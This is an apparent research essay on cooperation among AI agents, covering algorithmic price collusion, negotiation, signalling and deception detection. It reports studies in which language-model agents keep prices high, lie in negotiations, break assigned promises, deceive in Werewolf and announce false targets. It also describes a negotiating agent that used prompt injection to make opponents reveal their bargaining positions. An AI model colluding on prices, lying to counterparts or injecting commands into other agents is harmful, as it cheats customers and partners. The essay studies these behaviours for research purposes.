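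Prices also depend on how a firm sets up its agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. In that market, most older learning algorithms end up pricing close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high if they set a price every period and saw the full record of their rivals' prices. Agents that revised their pricing plan only every 25 periods, working from a summary, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who checked only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

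### What remains of the case for coordination

The harm to customers can exceed the gain to firms. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, moving from competitive to monopoly prices would raise the two firms' combined profit by about 23. By the standard formula for this kind of demand, customers would lose about 39, so total welfare would fall by about 16.

Only the welfare test detects this loss, as with any price-fixing ring. The gap test misses it because the firms don't count as exploiters.

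Skill at coordinating therefore does not help one participant exploit another when their interests coincide. It may do so when they prefer different conventions, and it can help them harm outsiders even when they agree completely.

This creates a difficulty for research on zero-shot coordination, which aims to let agents from different developers work together without prior contact. Such coordination would be valuable for self-driving cars, but customers are currently protected in part because different pricing agents fail to understand each other. Keppo and colleagues found that Q-learning algorithms couldn't interpret the price signals that language-model agents used to try to establish cooperation. If agents become better at coordinating with unfamiliar agents in general, that protection may weaken. Evaluators should therefore test new coordination methods in markets as well as in games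 like Hanabi, and measure the effect on customers.

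## Bargaining that creates value and bargaining that claims it

When agents prefer different conventions, choosing one also decides who gains more from it. Similarly, in most deals both sides gain by agreeing but disagree about which agreement is best. Negotiators therefore need to be able to create value, which means enlarging the joint gain, and to claim value, which means getting a larger share of that gain. Value creation is an obvious candidate to promote if researchers can develop it without also making agents better at claiming value.

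The standard terms come from McKersie and Walton's *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1991, first published in 1965). Distributive bargaining is competition over how to divide something limited, so, as MIT Sloan explains, one side's gain is the other's loss. Integrative bargaining is problem-solving that increases what the parties can gain together.

A party's reservation point is the worst deal it would accept instead of walking away, and its surplus is how far a deal improves on that. In the earlier television example, the owner's reservation point was $50 and the buyer's was $100. Any price in between gives them a joint surplus of $50, so haggling over the price is purely distributive. Adding a second issue can increase what there is to share. If the buyer would pay $20 extra to have the television today, and delivering it today costs the owner $5, agreeing on delivery today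 adds $15 to the joint surplus, whatever the price.

### The negotiator's dilemma

Suppose A and B are negotiating over two issues, and they can divide each one in any proportion. Winning the first issue completely is worth 7 to A and 3 to B, and winning the second completely is worth 3 to A and 7 to B. Both get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Agreement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
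| Each takes the issue it values more | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| The same, but A also takes a fifth of the second issue | 7.6 | 5.6 | 13.2 |

Both prefer the trade to an even split, but to find it they have to learn about each other's priorities. Suppose B reveals that it cares most about the second issue. A can answer honestly that it cares most about the first. Or A can pretend to care a lot about the second issue too, and present giving up four-fifths of it as a concession in return for the first. Compared with the honest trade, A then gains 0.6 and B loses 1.4, because the fifth that A takes is worth less to A than to B.

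A could not have planned this without knowing which issue B wanted. But sharing the information that lets negotiators create value also leaves whoever shares it open to exploitation. David Lax and James Sebenius called this problem the negotiator's dilemma in the 1980s. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* describes the same problem and predicts that experienced negotiators will outperform naive ones on competitive tasks.

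If both agents feign interest in this way, each gets 6.2. Whatever the other agent does, feigning raises an agent's own payoff by 0.6 and lowers the other's by 1.4. Negotiating honestly is therefore like helping in the donation game, since the honest agent gives up 0.6 and its partner gains 1.4.

An agent that expects a dishonest partner can still benefit from disclosing its priorities. B gets 5.6 after revealing its priorities to a dishonest A, more than the 5 it would get from an even split. B would do better to keep quiet only if A took more than two-sevenths of the second issue.

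Feigning is also risky for A. If B walks away, A loses the 7 it could have had by being honest, so A gains from bluffing only if it makes fewer than about 8% of negotiations fail. In the scheduling negotiations studied in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), deception improved the deceiver's result, while agents that used persuasion or coercion lost most of their gains to failed deals. In *On Creating and Claiming Value in Negotiations*, Bac (2001) modelled negotiators who can make misleading offers to claim value instead of creating it, and found that early rounds may then end in impasse.

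Skill at discovering a partner's priorities passes the welfare test defined earlier but fails the gap test. Suppose half the agents in a population are cooperators, who negotiate honestly, and half are exploiters, who feign interest whenever they know what to feign. Without the skill, everyone splits both issues evenly and gets 5. Once everyone has it, cooperators average 6.3 and exploiters 6.9. Both groups are better off, but cooperators go from level with exploiters to 0.6 behind. They would draw level again if they could also spot 60% of the bluffs and insisted on an even split whenever they spotted one.

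### Measuring joint gain and share separately

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models from 2025 on negotiation exercises adapted from business school courses. They measured value creation as the percentage of the largest possible joint surplus that the two sides achieved, and value claiming as each side's share of the joint surplus. For comparison, 23 pairs of business school students negotiated a job offer with several issues, such as salary, start date and location, and achieved 87.4% of the maximum joint surplus on average.

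Each model negotiated the same job offer with a copy of itself, and then faced the other models in different exercises. The researchers repeated this with scaffolding, which added two private steps before each message. The model first summarised the offers so far and inferred the other side's priorities and limits, then planned what to do next. The table gives the results for six of the models. The last column covers exercises with more than one issue.

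| Model | Joint surplus with a copy of itself | The same, with scaffolding | Share against other models, without scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 56.1% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 | 0.938 | 44.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 50.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 47.1% |

The models that were good at claiming value were not always good at creating it. Claude Opus 4.5 took a larger share than any other model, but two copies of it bargaining with each other missed a fifth of the available surplus. Grok 3 Mini created about as much value as the students when paired with itself, but got less than half of the surplus against other models. The comparison is rough because the two skills were measured on different exercises. However, one exercise in the last column was a very similar job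 offer, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first in that one too.

Scaffolding mostly helped the weaker models. Six of the 13 models created significantly more value with it, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which had already beaten the students, did not improve significantly. With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students.

However, scaffolding also helped models claim value. The planning instructions told them to give up what mattered little to them and a lot to the other side, but also to open with ambitious offers and get as much as they could. Scaffolding is more attractive because the two sides' shares always add up to 100%, so if every agent has the same scaffolding, the average share stays at half while the joint surplus grows. Individual models can still lose out. Once all the models had scaffolding, ERNIE 4.5's share rose from 42.4% to 53.1% and Claude Opus 4.5's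 fell to 50.8%, but o4-mini's, already the smallest, fell from 36.5% to 30.6%.

People did worst when price was the only issue. Students who sold a property to GPT-5 got 39.7% of the surplus on average. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students who had been coached on how to create value got 53.8% against GPT-5 with scaffolding, which was not significantly different from half. The students were always the sellers in the property exercise, so their role may explain part of the difference.

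### What lying was worth

Zhu and colleagues also had a language model check each negotiator's messages against the facts of the exercise and count the false claims. Without scaffolding, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 told 34 and Grok 4 told 11. Many models lied more when price was the only issue, with o4-mini going from 6 lies per 100 messages to 47. The researchers suggest that negotiators who can only argue about price rely on claims that are hard to check, such as quotes from competitors. But Gemini 3 Pro lied only half as often in price-only exercises.

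In exercises with several issues, negotiators who lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the joint surplus. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between their lie rates went with an extra 1.9 percentage points. The larger share alone doesn't show that lying was worthwhile, because an agent whose share rises from 50% to 51.9% is still worse off if the joint surplus shrinks by more than about 4%. The analysis also left out failed negotiations, where a liar might lose the most. A second model tended to rate negotiators who got larger shares as less suitable for repeat business.

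### Warmth and dominance

Closing a deal at all can matter more than getting good terms. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and each faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics).

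Warm agents closed more deals but earned less from each one. In the exercises with several issues, the extra deals more than made up for this. For example, an agent that closed 90% of its negotiations at 5 points each would average 4.5, while one that closed 70% at 6 points would average 4.2. Warm agents also created more value overall, but apparently only because they reached more agreements, as the agreements were not significantly more valuable. When dominant agents reached a deal, they earned more from it but created less value.

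The competitors chose how warm and dominant to make their agents, so other differences between the instructions may explain some of these results. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes experiments that would vary the two traits independently. Agents can be very warm and very dominant at once, which people rarely manage. We don't yet know which combination creates the most value or which claims the most.

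The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, embedding commands in its messages to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% on its opponents' ratings of the experience. Before negotiating, the best all-round agent worked out both sides' likely priorities and its own reservation point, and it had safeguards to keep opponents from seeing this analysis. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. Its preparation probably helped with both, just as knowing B's priorities helped A with both.

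### Who gets the surplus

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* gives some reason to hope that creating value and claiming it are separable skills. In its simulated supply chain, a buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. Across nine models and 9,840 negotiations, agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. More capable models created more value, with the top tier achieving 98.9% of that surplus and the lowest tier 91.0%.

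The division of the surplus depended more on which company made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. But among OpenAI's models, the more capable one was better at claiming surplus. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% from a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

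Instructions about how patient each agent should be had the strongest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. A model's owner may therefore be able to make it claim more value by adding a line to its instructions, even if developers trained it mainly to create value.

The lowest tier of models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top. The paper recommends checking automatically that each contract is profitable. This check plausibly has asymmetric benefit, because it protects agents from deals that are worse than no deal, and an exploiter that sets the terms needs it less. It would not have helped B in the two-issue example, though, because 5.6 is still better than no deal.

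### Cooperators who disagree about what is fair

Two honest cooperators can also fail to agree. Suppose they can carry out a project in two ways. Plan X gives the first agent 4 and the second 1, while plan Y gives each 2. If they don't settle on the same plan, both get 0.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) calls such situations asymmetric bargaining problems. Different principles of fairness favour different outcomes in them. Plan X has the larger total, 5 instead of 4, but Plan Y is better for whichever agent is worse off. Tossing a coin to choose between the plans gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, which is best by a third principle, maximising the product of their average payoffs. Companies that train their agents separately might each choose a reasonable principle and still end up with agents that can't make a deal.

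Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining problems, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same principle and much worse if they had learned different ones. In one game, agents mistook a partner with a different principle for a cheat and punished it. An evaluator who only counted uncooperative moves could make the same mistake and classify a cooperator as an exploiter.

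The researchers then gave some agents a list of acceptable principles instead of one. If such an agent noticed its partner following a different principle, it picked again from its own list. It punished only what it judged to be real defection. This made cooperation much more successful. In the simpler of the two bargaining games, agents failed to coordinate only if their lists shared no principles.

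But flexible agents are easier to exploit. The next table shows the average payoffs in the project example if two flexible agents toss a coin.

| | Second agent accepts either plan | Second agent insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts either plan** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on X** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a form of Chicken, in which it is better to insist against a flexible partner and to be flexible against one that insists. For both agents in this example, flexibility is the better choice only if more than a third of potential partners insist. An agent that accommodates others misses fewer deals but gets worse terms from partners that don't accommodate it, a trade-off that Stastny and colleagues consider fundamental.

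An agent can limit its losses by accepting only impartial principles, meaning those that would give the same verdict if the two agents swapped places. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which one outcome is worth 15 to the first agent and 10 to the second, while the other is worth 1 and 11. The second agent slightly prefers the second outcome, but no impartial principle favours it, so a flexible partner can safely refuse it. However, the agents in their experiments knew each other's payoffs. If agents must rely on what their partners tell them, an exploiter could misreport its payoffs to make a greedy demand look fair.

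### Training agents to create value

Developers could reward agents only for the joint surplus to avoid teaching them to claim value, but then the reward wouldn't depend on who gets the surplus. Selling the television for $51 produces the same joint surplus as selling it for $99, so the agent would have no reason to hold out for a better price, and few owners would want it to negotiate for them. Models may already be too quick to concede. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) suggests that training them to be agreeable gives them a reason to do so.

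Rewarding the product of the two sides' surpluses would avoid this problem. For the television, the product is 625 at a price of $75 but only 49 at $51. In the two-issue example, it is 49 if A is honest and about 43 if A feigns interest, so this reward would discourage feigning as well. But developers have a commercial reason not to use it. An agent trained only to maximise its own surplus would earn its owner 7.6 instead of 7 against an honest partner, so customers who compare agents by their earnings would choose it.

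Another approach is to change the rules so that honesty is safe even for selfish agents. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders can't gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Such rules don't guarantee that agents will be completely honest, though. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction with this property 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, but the other did so only 3.3% of the time, although it usually came close. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most.

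Negotiators can also propose terms that make bluffing expensive. In one exercise that Zhu and colleagues used, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm, and the inventor is more optimistic than the firm that regulators will approve it. Suppose the firm puts the chance of approval at 20% and the inventor says it is 80%. The firm offers to replace $50 of the upfront payment with a $100 bonus if regulators approve. The firm saves $30 on average by its own estimate, and the inventor gains $30 on average by the estimate they stated. But if the inventor was exaggerating and really expects a 30% chance, they would expect to lose $20 on average by accepting.

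The firm loses whatever the inventor gains from the bonus, but the bonus can make a deal possible when the two sides disagree about what the invention is worth. Only an inventor who thinks approval is more likely than not should want it. Skill at designing such terms therefore helps honest negotiators more than those who bluff, which makes it a better candidate for promotion than skill at discovering a partner's priorities.

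## Signalling intentions and trustworthiness

Agents that want to cooperate have to make their intentions believable, much as the licensing bonus made the inventor's optimism believable. Cooperators and exploiters both gain if a partner believes them when they say "I will help if you do".

A costly signal is an act that reveals the sender's type, because a sender of the other type would not find it worthwhile. Cheap talk is free to send and binds no one. The two have different strengths, and the arguments for promoting them depend on different assumptions.

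### How much a costless message can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. The more similar their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

Suppose a contractor knows how many hours a job will take, and a client decides how many to pay for. All lengths from 0 to 100 hours are equally likely. The client wants to pay for exactly the hours needed, while the contractor wants to be paid for 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the hours paid for and the hours it wants paid for.

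If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would add 10 hours to every estimate. But the client can believe a contractor who says only whether the job will take more or less than 30 hours. The client then pays for the average job in that range, which is 15 hours if the answer is "less" and 65 if it is "more". For a 25-hour job, the contractor wants to be paid for 35 hours, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. For a 30-hour job it wants 40, which is halfway between the two, so either answer suits it equally well.

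A contractor who wanted only 5 extra hours could credibly distinguish three ranges. One who wanted 25 or more could convey nothing, so the client should pay for 50 hours whatever the contractor says. *The Confidence Game* (2026) calls this "uninformative babbling".

In a single round of the donation game, promises should also carry no information, because cooperators and exploiters both want their partner to donate. Such cheap talk may still matter if agents deal mainly with their neighbours, because cooperators can then benefit from clustering together. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) models agents that can signal an intention to cooperate before playing a donation game. In the simulations of *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), cheap talk on a network sustained cooperation even when agents sometimes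 tried strategies at random.

### Whether listeners can ignore harmful messages

Dafoe and colleagues suggested that cheap talk favours cooperation because listeners can ignore it. An agent that ignores every message does as well as if the channel didn't exist, so it should listen only when listening makes it better off. If liars make a channel unreliable, agents should stop listening to them.

Even if this is right, exploiters can gain more than cooperators. Suppose half of a population are cooperators, who help only partners that promise to help in return, and half are exploiters, who promise and then do nothing. Without messages, nobody helps and everyone gets 0. With messages, cooperators average 0.5 and exploiters average 1.5. Cooperators should keep listening unless more than two-thirds of those who promise are exploiters. The channel passes the welfare test because welfare rises, but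 it fails the gap test because cooperators go from level with exploiters to 1 behind.

The argument also depends on listeners noticing when a channel is harming them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language-model agents play repeated games in which each agent announced an action publicly and then chose one privately. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order. A single Llama 4 Maverick agent earned 0.02 per round when playing with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, who earned 2.62 each. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37 each. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, but the others ordered the expensive one. It would have earned at least 2 per round by always ordering the expensive dish.

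The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though the agents saw all the announcements, orders and payoffs after every round and rated how much they trusted each other. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else, earning −0.10 with Claude and 0.23 with GPT-5.2. A subtler liar would be harder to catch. If a listener gains 1 from each of nine honest messages and then loses 20 because the tenth is a lie, the channel looks rewarding until the loss has already happened.

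Claude and GPT-5.2 adapted to each other. At first both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish. They still earned only 2 each, when they could have earned 3 if everyone had ordered the cheap dish.

Listeners must also be free to stop listening, but often they aren't. An agent that handles customer complaints has to read them. In the negotiation competition described in the previous section, the agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages, and its opponents had to read those messages to negotiate.

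Ignoring a threat is safe only if the threat is empty. In the earlier coercion example, a target that didn't read the threat would lose 2 instead of the 1 it would lose by helping. Refusing to read threats works better if everyone knows about it in advance, because then nobody gains by making a threat.

### Messages between language models

In experiments, costless messages often help language models cooperate, sometimes in games where in theory they shouldn't. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, first tested an easy case, a Stag Hunt with four different models. Letting each model send one word beforehand raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

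*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a public goods game in which five copies of the same model could each contribute up to 20 tokens. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so an agent got back 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed. Across six models, agents contributed something in 59% of decisions without public messages and 92% with them. Grok 3 rose from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen Plus improved much less and often broke its promises.

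Private messages alone raised the average only to 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 55.5% without messages to 31.5%. That drop is hard to explain if agents ignore channels that harm them. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms that agents follow, while private ones allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce.

More cooperation did not always make the agents better off. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a four-player public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other.

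| Contributions multiplied by | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. There was little to exploit at the higher multiplier, because a contributor got back each token in full even after an equal split among four players. This difference fits Crawford and Sobel's result that messages are more useful when interests agree.

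Some of the benefit may also have little to do with trust. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models in four two-player games and found that messages raised average payoffs in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. But without messages, two of the models mostly alternated between their two actions, even in a game where cooperating was better whatever the other player did. Across all the models and games, agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. The messages may partly have steadied play that was already erratic.

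These results also do not show that the promises are reliable. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine leading models in one-off games, and the models broke them in 56.6% of scenarios.

### Signals that only cooperators can afford

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how the effort needed to send a signal can make it believable. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A given amount of education takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain qualification and 1 to everyone else. If the effort of getting the qualification is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for productive workers and 1.5 for the others, only the productive workers will get it, because it raises pay by 1. Employers can then use the qualification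 to tell the two groups apart, even if the course teaches nothing.

In the donation game, a partner's trust in a single round is worth 2 to a cooperator, who helps in return, and 3 to an exploiter, who doesn't. A signal that reduces both types' payoffs by the same amount therefore can't single out cooperators. Both would send it if the reduction were below 2, and only exploiters would send it if the reduction were between 2 and 3. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts "burned money", which reduces every type of sender's payoff equally, with Spence's kind of signal.

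The comparison changes if the agents may meet again. A cooperator might then expect several rounds of mutual help, while an exploiter's partner might leave after the first round.

| Rounds a cooperator expects | Value of trust to a cooperator | Value of trust to an exploiter | Prices that only cooperators would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 to 10 |
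| 20 | 40 | 3 | 3 to 40 |

With five rounds, an agent could show that it means to cooperate by paying 5 for something useless. If the number of rounds is uncertain but the chance of another round is always above one in three, there is a price that only agents who mean to cooperate would pay. Helping became worthwhile against tit-for-tat at the same threshold in the first section.

An evaluator therefore can't say whether signalling favours cooperators without knowing what future interactions the signallers expect. It also depends on how much an exploiter can gain. If a single signal wins the trust of four partners, it is worth 12 to an exploiter, more than the 10 a cooperator expects from one partner. An exploiter that helps for four rounds and cheats in the fifth earns 11, which is also more than the cooperator's 10.

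### Wasteful signals and convincing threats

Signals can make everyone worse off even when they distinguish people perfectly. In Spence's example, if half of the workers are productive and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. When a qualification separates the two groups, the less productive workers get 1 and the productive ones get 1.25, which is their wage of 2 minus the qualification's cost of 0.75. No worker can do better by changing only their own choice, because a productive worker without the qualification would get only 1.

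The same can happen among agents. Suppose strangers approach an established cooperator, and half of them are exploiters. If it tries each stranger once and drops those that cheat, it gains 10 from half of them and loses 1 to the rest, averaging 4.5 per stranger. If it accepts only strangers that give up slightly over 3 to send a signal, its average rises to 5, but every cooperative stranger is about 3 worse off. Those strangers need the signal only if the established cooperator would otherwise turn everyone away, which makes sense only when exploiters outnumber cooperators by more than ten to one.

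Better signalling also makes threats more convincing. In the coercion example, the target loses 2 if it refuses a real threat and 1 if it gives in, so it should give in only if it thinks the threat is more likely than not to be real. If 30% of threats are real and the target can't tell which, it refuses them all and loses 0.6 on average.

Now suppose those who mean their threats find a signal that bluffers can't profitably copy. The target gives in to the real threats, refuses the others and loses only 0.3 on average. But the threatener now gains 3 from each real threat instead of nothing, so other agents have a reason to start making real threats. If the number of real threats more than doubles, the target is worse off than before.

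False threats can be useful too. In a game about sustainability, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what language-model agents said they would do next with what they did. Some promised peace and attacked, others threatened and did nothing, and others announced one target and attacked another. When the rules allowed lying, declarations that named a false target doubled from 17% to 34% of the total. An agent that could make its announcements more convincing would presumably gain from all these tactics.

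Cooperators also make threats, for example that they will punish a partner that defects. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied people and AI systems playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, over half of the recorded messages contained a threat of punishment. Cooperation followed 94.6% of these messages, compared with 94.4% of all messages. The threats may have made little difference, but cooperation was already so common that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit.

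### What receivers can and can't correct

Defenders of signalling can reply that receivers decide which signals to act on. If exploiters learn to fake a signal, receivers will stop rewarding it, and exploiters will no longer benefit from faking it.

Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs, found that receivers react this way. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the short proposals that workers send with their bids. Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort and helped predict whether the worker would complete it. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models became common, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the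 job, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the site introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. The decline began within the first month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers gave more weight to past work on the site, which is harder to fake but puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

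This adjustment also hurt honest senders. Because employers couldn't see who had used the tool, tailoring lost value even in letters written without it. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and were about as well off as before.

Receivers also have little reason to drop a signal that is informative but wasteful. The established cooperator gains 0.5 per stranger by insisting on a payment of 3 that it doesn't have to make itself. A target benefits from knowing which threats are real, even if its willingness to give in encourages more of them. The reply is therefore convincing about fake signals but not about wasteful ones or genuine threats.

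### Agents that can be copied, reset and rewritten

AI agents make many human signals less useful because agents can produce them with little effort. Readers can learn something about a busy person from a long, thoughtful message, but almost nothing about an agent that can write thousands of them. In the model of *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), receivers can still tell types of sender apart using a second kind of evidence that is harder to substitute and more difficult for an imitator to produce than for an honest sender. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that advertise their abilities to each other. If other agents can't verify the claims, they can't tell good providers from bad ones. They can do so only if maintaining an exaggerated claim leaves a provider worse off.

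An agent's future is also less clear than a person's. Spence observed that people who expect to stay in a market have a reason to build a reputation for accuracy, while those who appear only once do not. An agent that its owner deletes after one task has no reputation to protect, but the owner or developer may have one. Partners therefore need to know who stands to lose if the agent cheats. An exploiter can escape a bad reputation by restarting under a new name, but a signal can still stop it if it has to pay more than 3 to send the signal under each new name.

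Copying can make a signal too cheap to be useful. Suppose a developer pays 1,000 for a certificate of good behaviour that covers 1,000 copies of an agent. At only 1 per copy, an exploiter would buy the certificate and have all the copies cheat at once, collecting 3,000. To separate the types in the five-round example, the certificate would have to cost between 3,000 and 10,000.

A signal can reveal how an agent is disposed to behave now, but it is harder to deal with an owner who changes the agent's instructions or replaces its model after it has won a partner's trust. Whatever was given up to send the signal is already gone by then, so it does nothing to discourage the change.

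A refundable deposit would avoid this. Suppose an agent hands over 4 at the start and gets it back only if it never cheats. Cheating gains it at most 3 in any round, so it would lose by cheating whichever version was running, even if it expected no further dealings. An honest agent would get its deposit back, so much less would be wasted than with a useless payment. But the agents would need someone they both trusted to hold the money and decide whether either had cheated.

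## Producing deception and detecting it

When nobody trustworthy can hold a deposit, an agent has to judge for itself whether a partner is telling the truth. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, adopt a common definition of deception: a deliberate attempt, successful or not, to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is untrue. A seller can therefore deceive a buyer without saying anything false, by keeping quiet about a fault or changing the subject.

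Detecting deception seems to help cooperators, while producing it seems to help exploiters. In the recognition example, better judgement protected cooperators and was useless to exploiters until they began choosing their victims. An exploiter that falsely promises to help gets a payoff of 3 only if its partner believes the promise. If this division always held, researchers could improve detection and avoid work on deception.

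### Honest agents with something to hide

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves. They kill someone each night, and by day everyone debates whom to expel. One of the non-werewolves, the Seer, learns another player's role each night but often hides this at first, because the werewolves would want to kill a known Seer. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game and, after each public statement they made, privately report whether it was deceptive. Models playing the Seer labelled 45 of their 61 statements deceptive.

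Better detection would help the villagers find the werewolves, but it would also help the werewolves find the Seer. The other players were bad at telling protective deception from harmful deception. On average, they suspected Seers slightly more than werewolves, and suspicion of a Seer fell from 57% to 49% after the Seer revealed what it knew.

The ability to detect deception can also do harm outside games. A person who is alone at home may tell a suspicious caller that a friend is in the next room, and a burglar who could detect the lie would be more dangerous.

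### When lying pays

Suppose an exploiter gains 3 if its partner believes a lie and loses 1 if the partner detects it. If partners detect a share p of lies, a lie is worth

3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

on average, so lying pays until detection exceeds 75%. If the loss is 9, a lie is worth 3 − 12p, and lying pays only until detection exceeds 25%. In general, a lie that either gains g or loses l pays as long as p is below g/(g + l).

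Detection therefore doesn't have to improve as fast as deception if liars lose enough when caught. If better lying cuts the share of lies that partners detect from 80% to 30%, lying is still not worthwhile when the loss from being caught is above 7.

These thresholds assume that the liar would otherwise get nothing. An agent that could earn 2 by cooperating honestly has less reason to lie.

| Liar's loss on detection | Lying beats doing nothing if detection is below | Lying beats honest cooperation if detection is below |
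|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 17% |
| 9 | 25% | 8% |

So far partners have always believed honest agents, but real judges also make false accusations. Wright and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis of nearly 24,500 judgements, in which people told truth from lies 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. People generally recognise about 65% of true statements but only 40% of lies, partly because they assume that most statements are true. Whether a lie is detected also seems to depend more on the liar than on the judge. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) found that self-described good liars most often reported embedding their lies in truthful information.

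Suppose agents judged messages as well as people do, and every agent that seemed to be lying suffered the same loss. A liar would gain 3 in 60% of cases, so lying would stop being worthwhile once the loss exceeded 4.5. But an honest agent would gain 2 in 65% of cases and be falsely accused in the other 35%, so honest cooperation would stop being worthwhile once the loss exceeded 3.7. Any loss large enough to deter liars would therefore also deter honest agents.

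A penalty avoids this problem if it depends on what an agent later does rather than on how its message sounds. In the donation game, the partner soon finds out whether the promised help arrives, and the liar's reputation can suffer. Heavy penalties are therefore a good substitute for accurate judgement only where lies are eventually discovered.

### Language models in hidden-role games

Agarwal and her co-authors ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves among eight players. The werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. When players called a statement deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive 72% of the time, but players missed about half of the deceptive statements. Their overall accuracy was 52%. They improved over a game, with average suspicion of werewolves rising from about 52% to 62% while suspicion of villagers stayed level. *Looking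 Into The Past* (2026) likewise found that a language model detected deceptive messages better when it could see the earlier conversation.

The paper reviews several earlier studies in which models lied well and detected lies poorly, including one in which GPT-4 impostors were convincing and their opponents rarely identified them. Its own numbers are less reliable. It doesn't name the model it tested, and it gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another. Speakers labelled 69% of the 324 statements deceptive, so a player that called every statement a lie would have beaten the reported accuracy of 52%.

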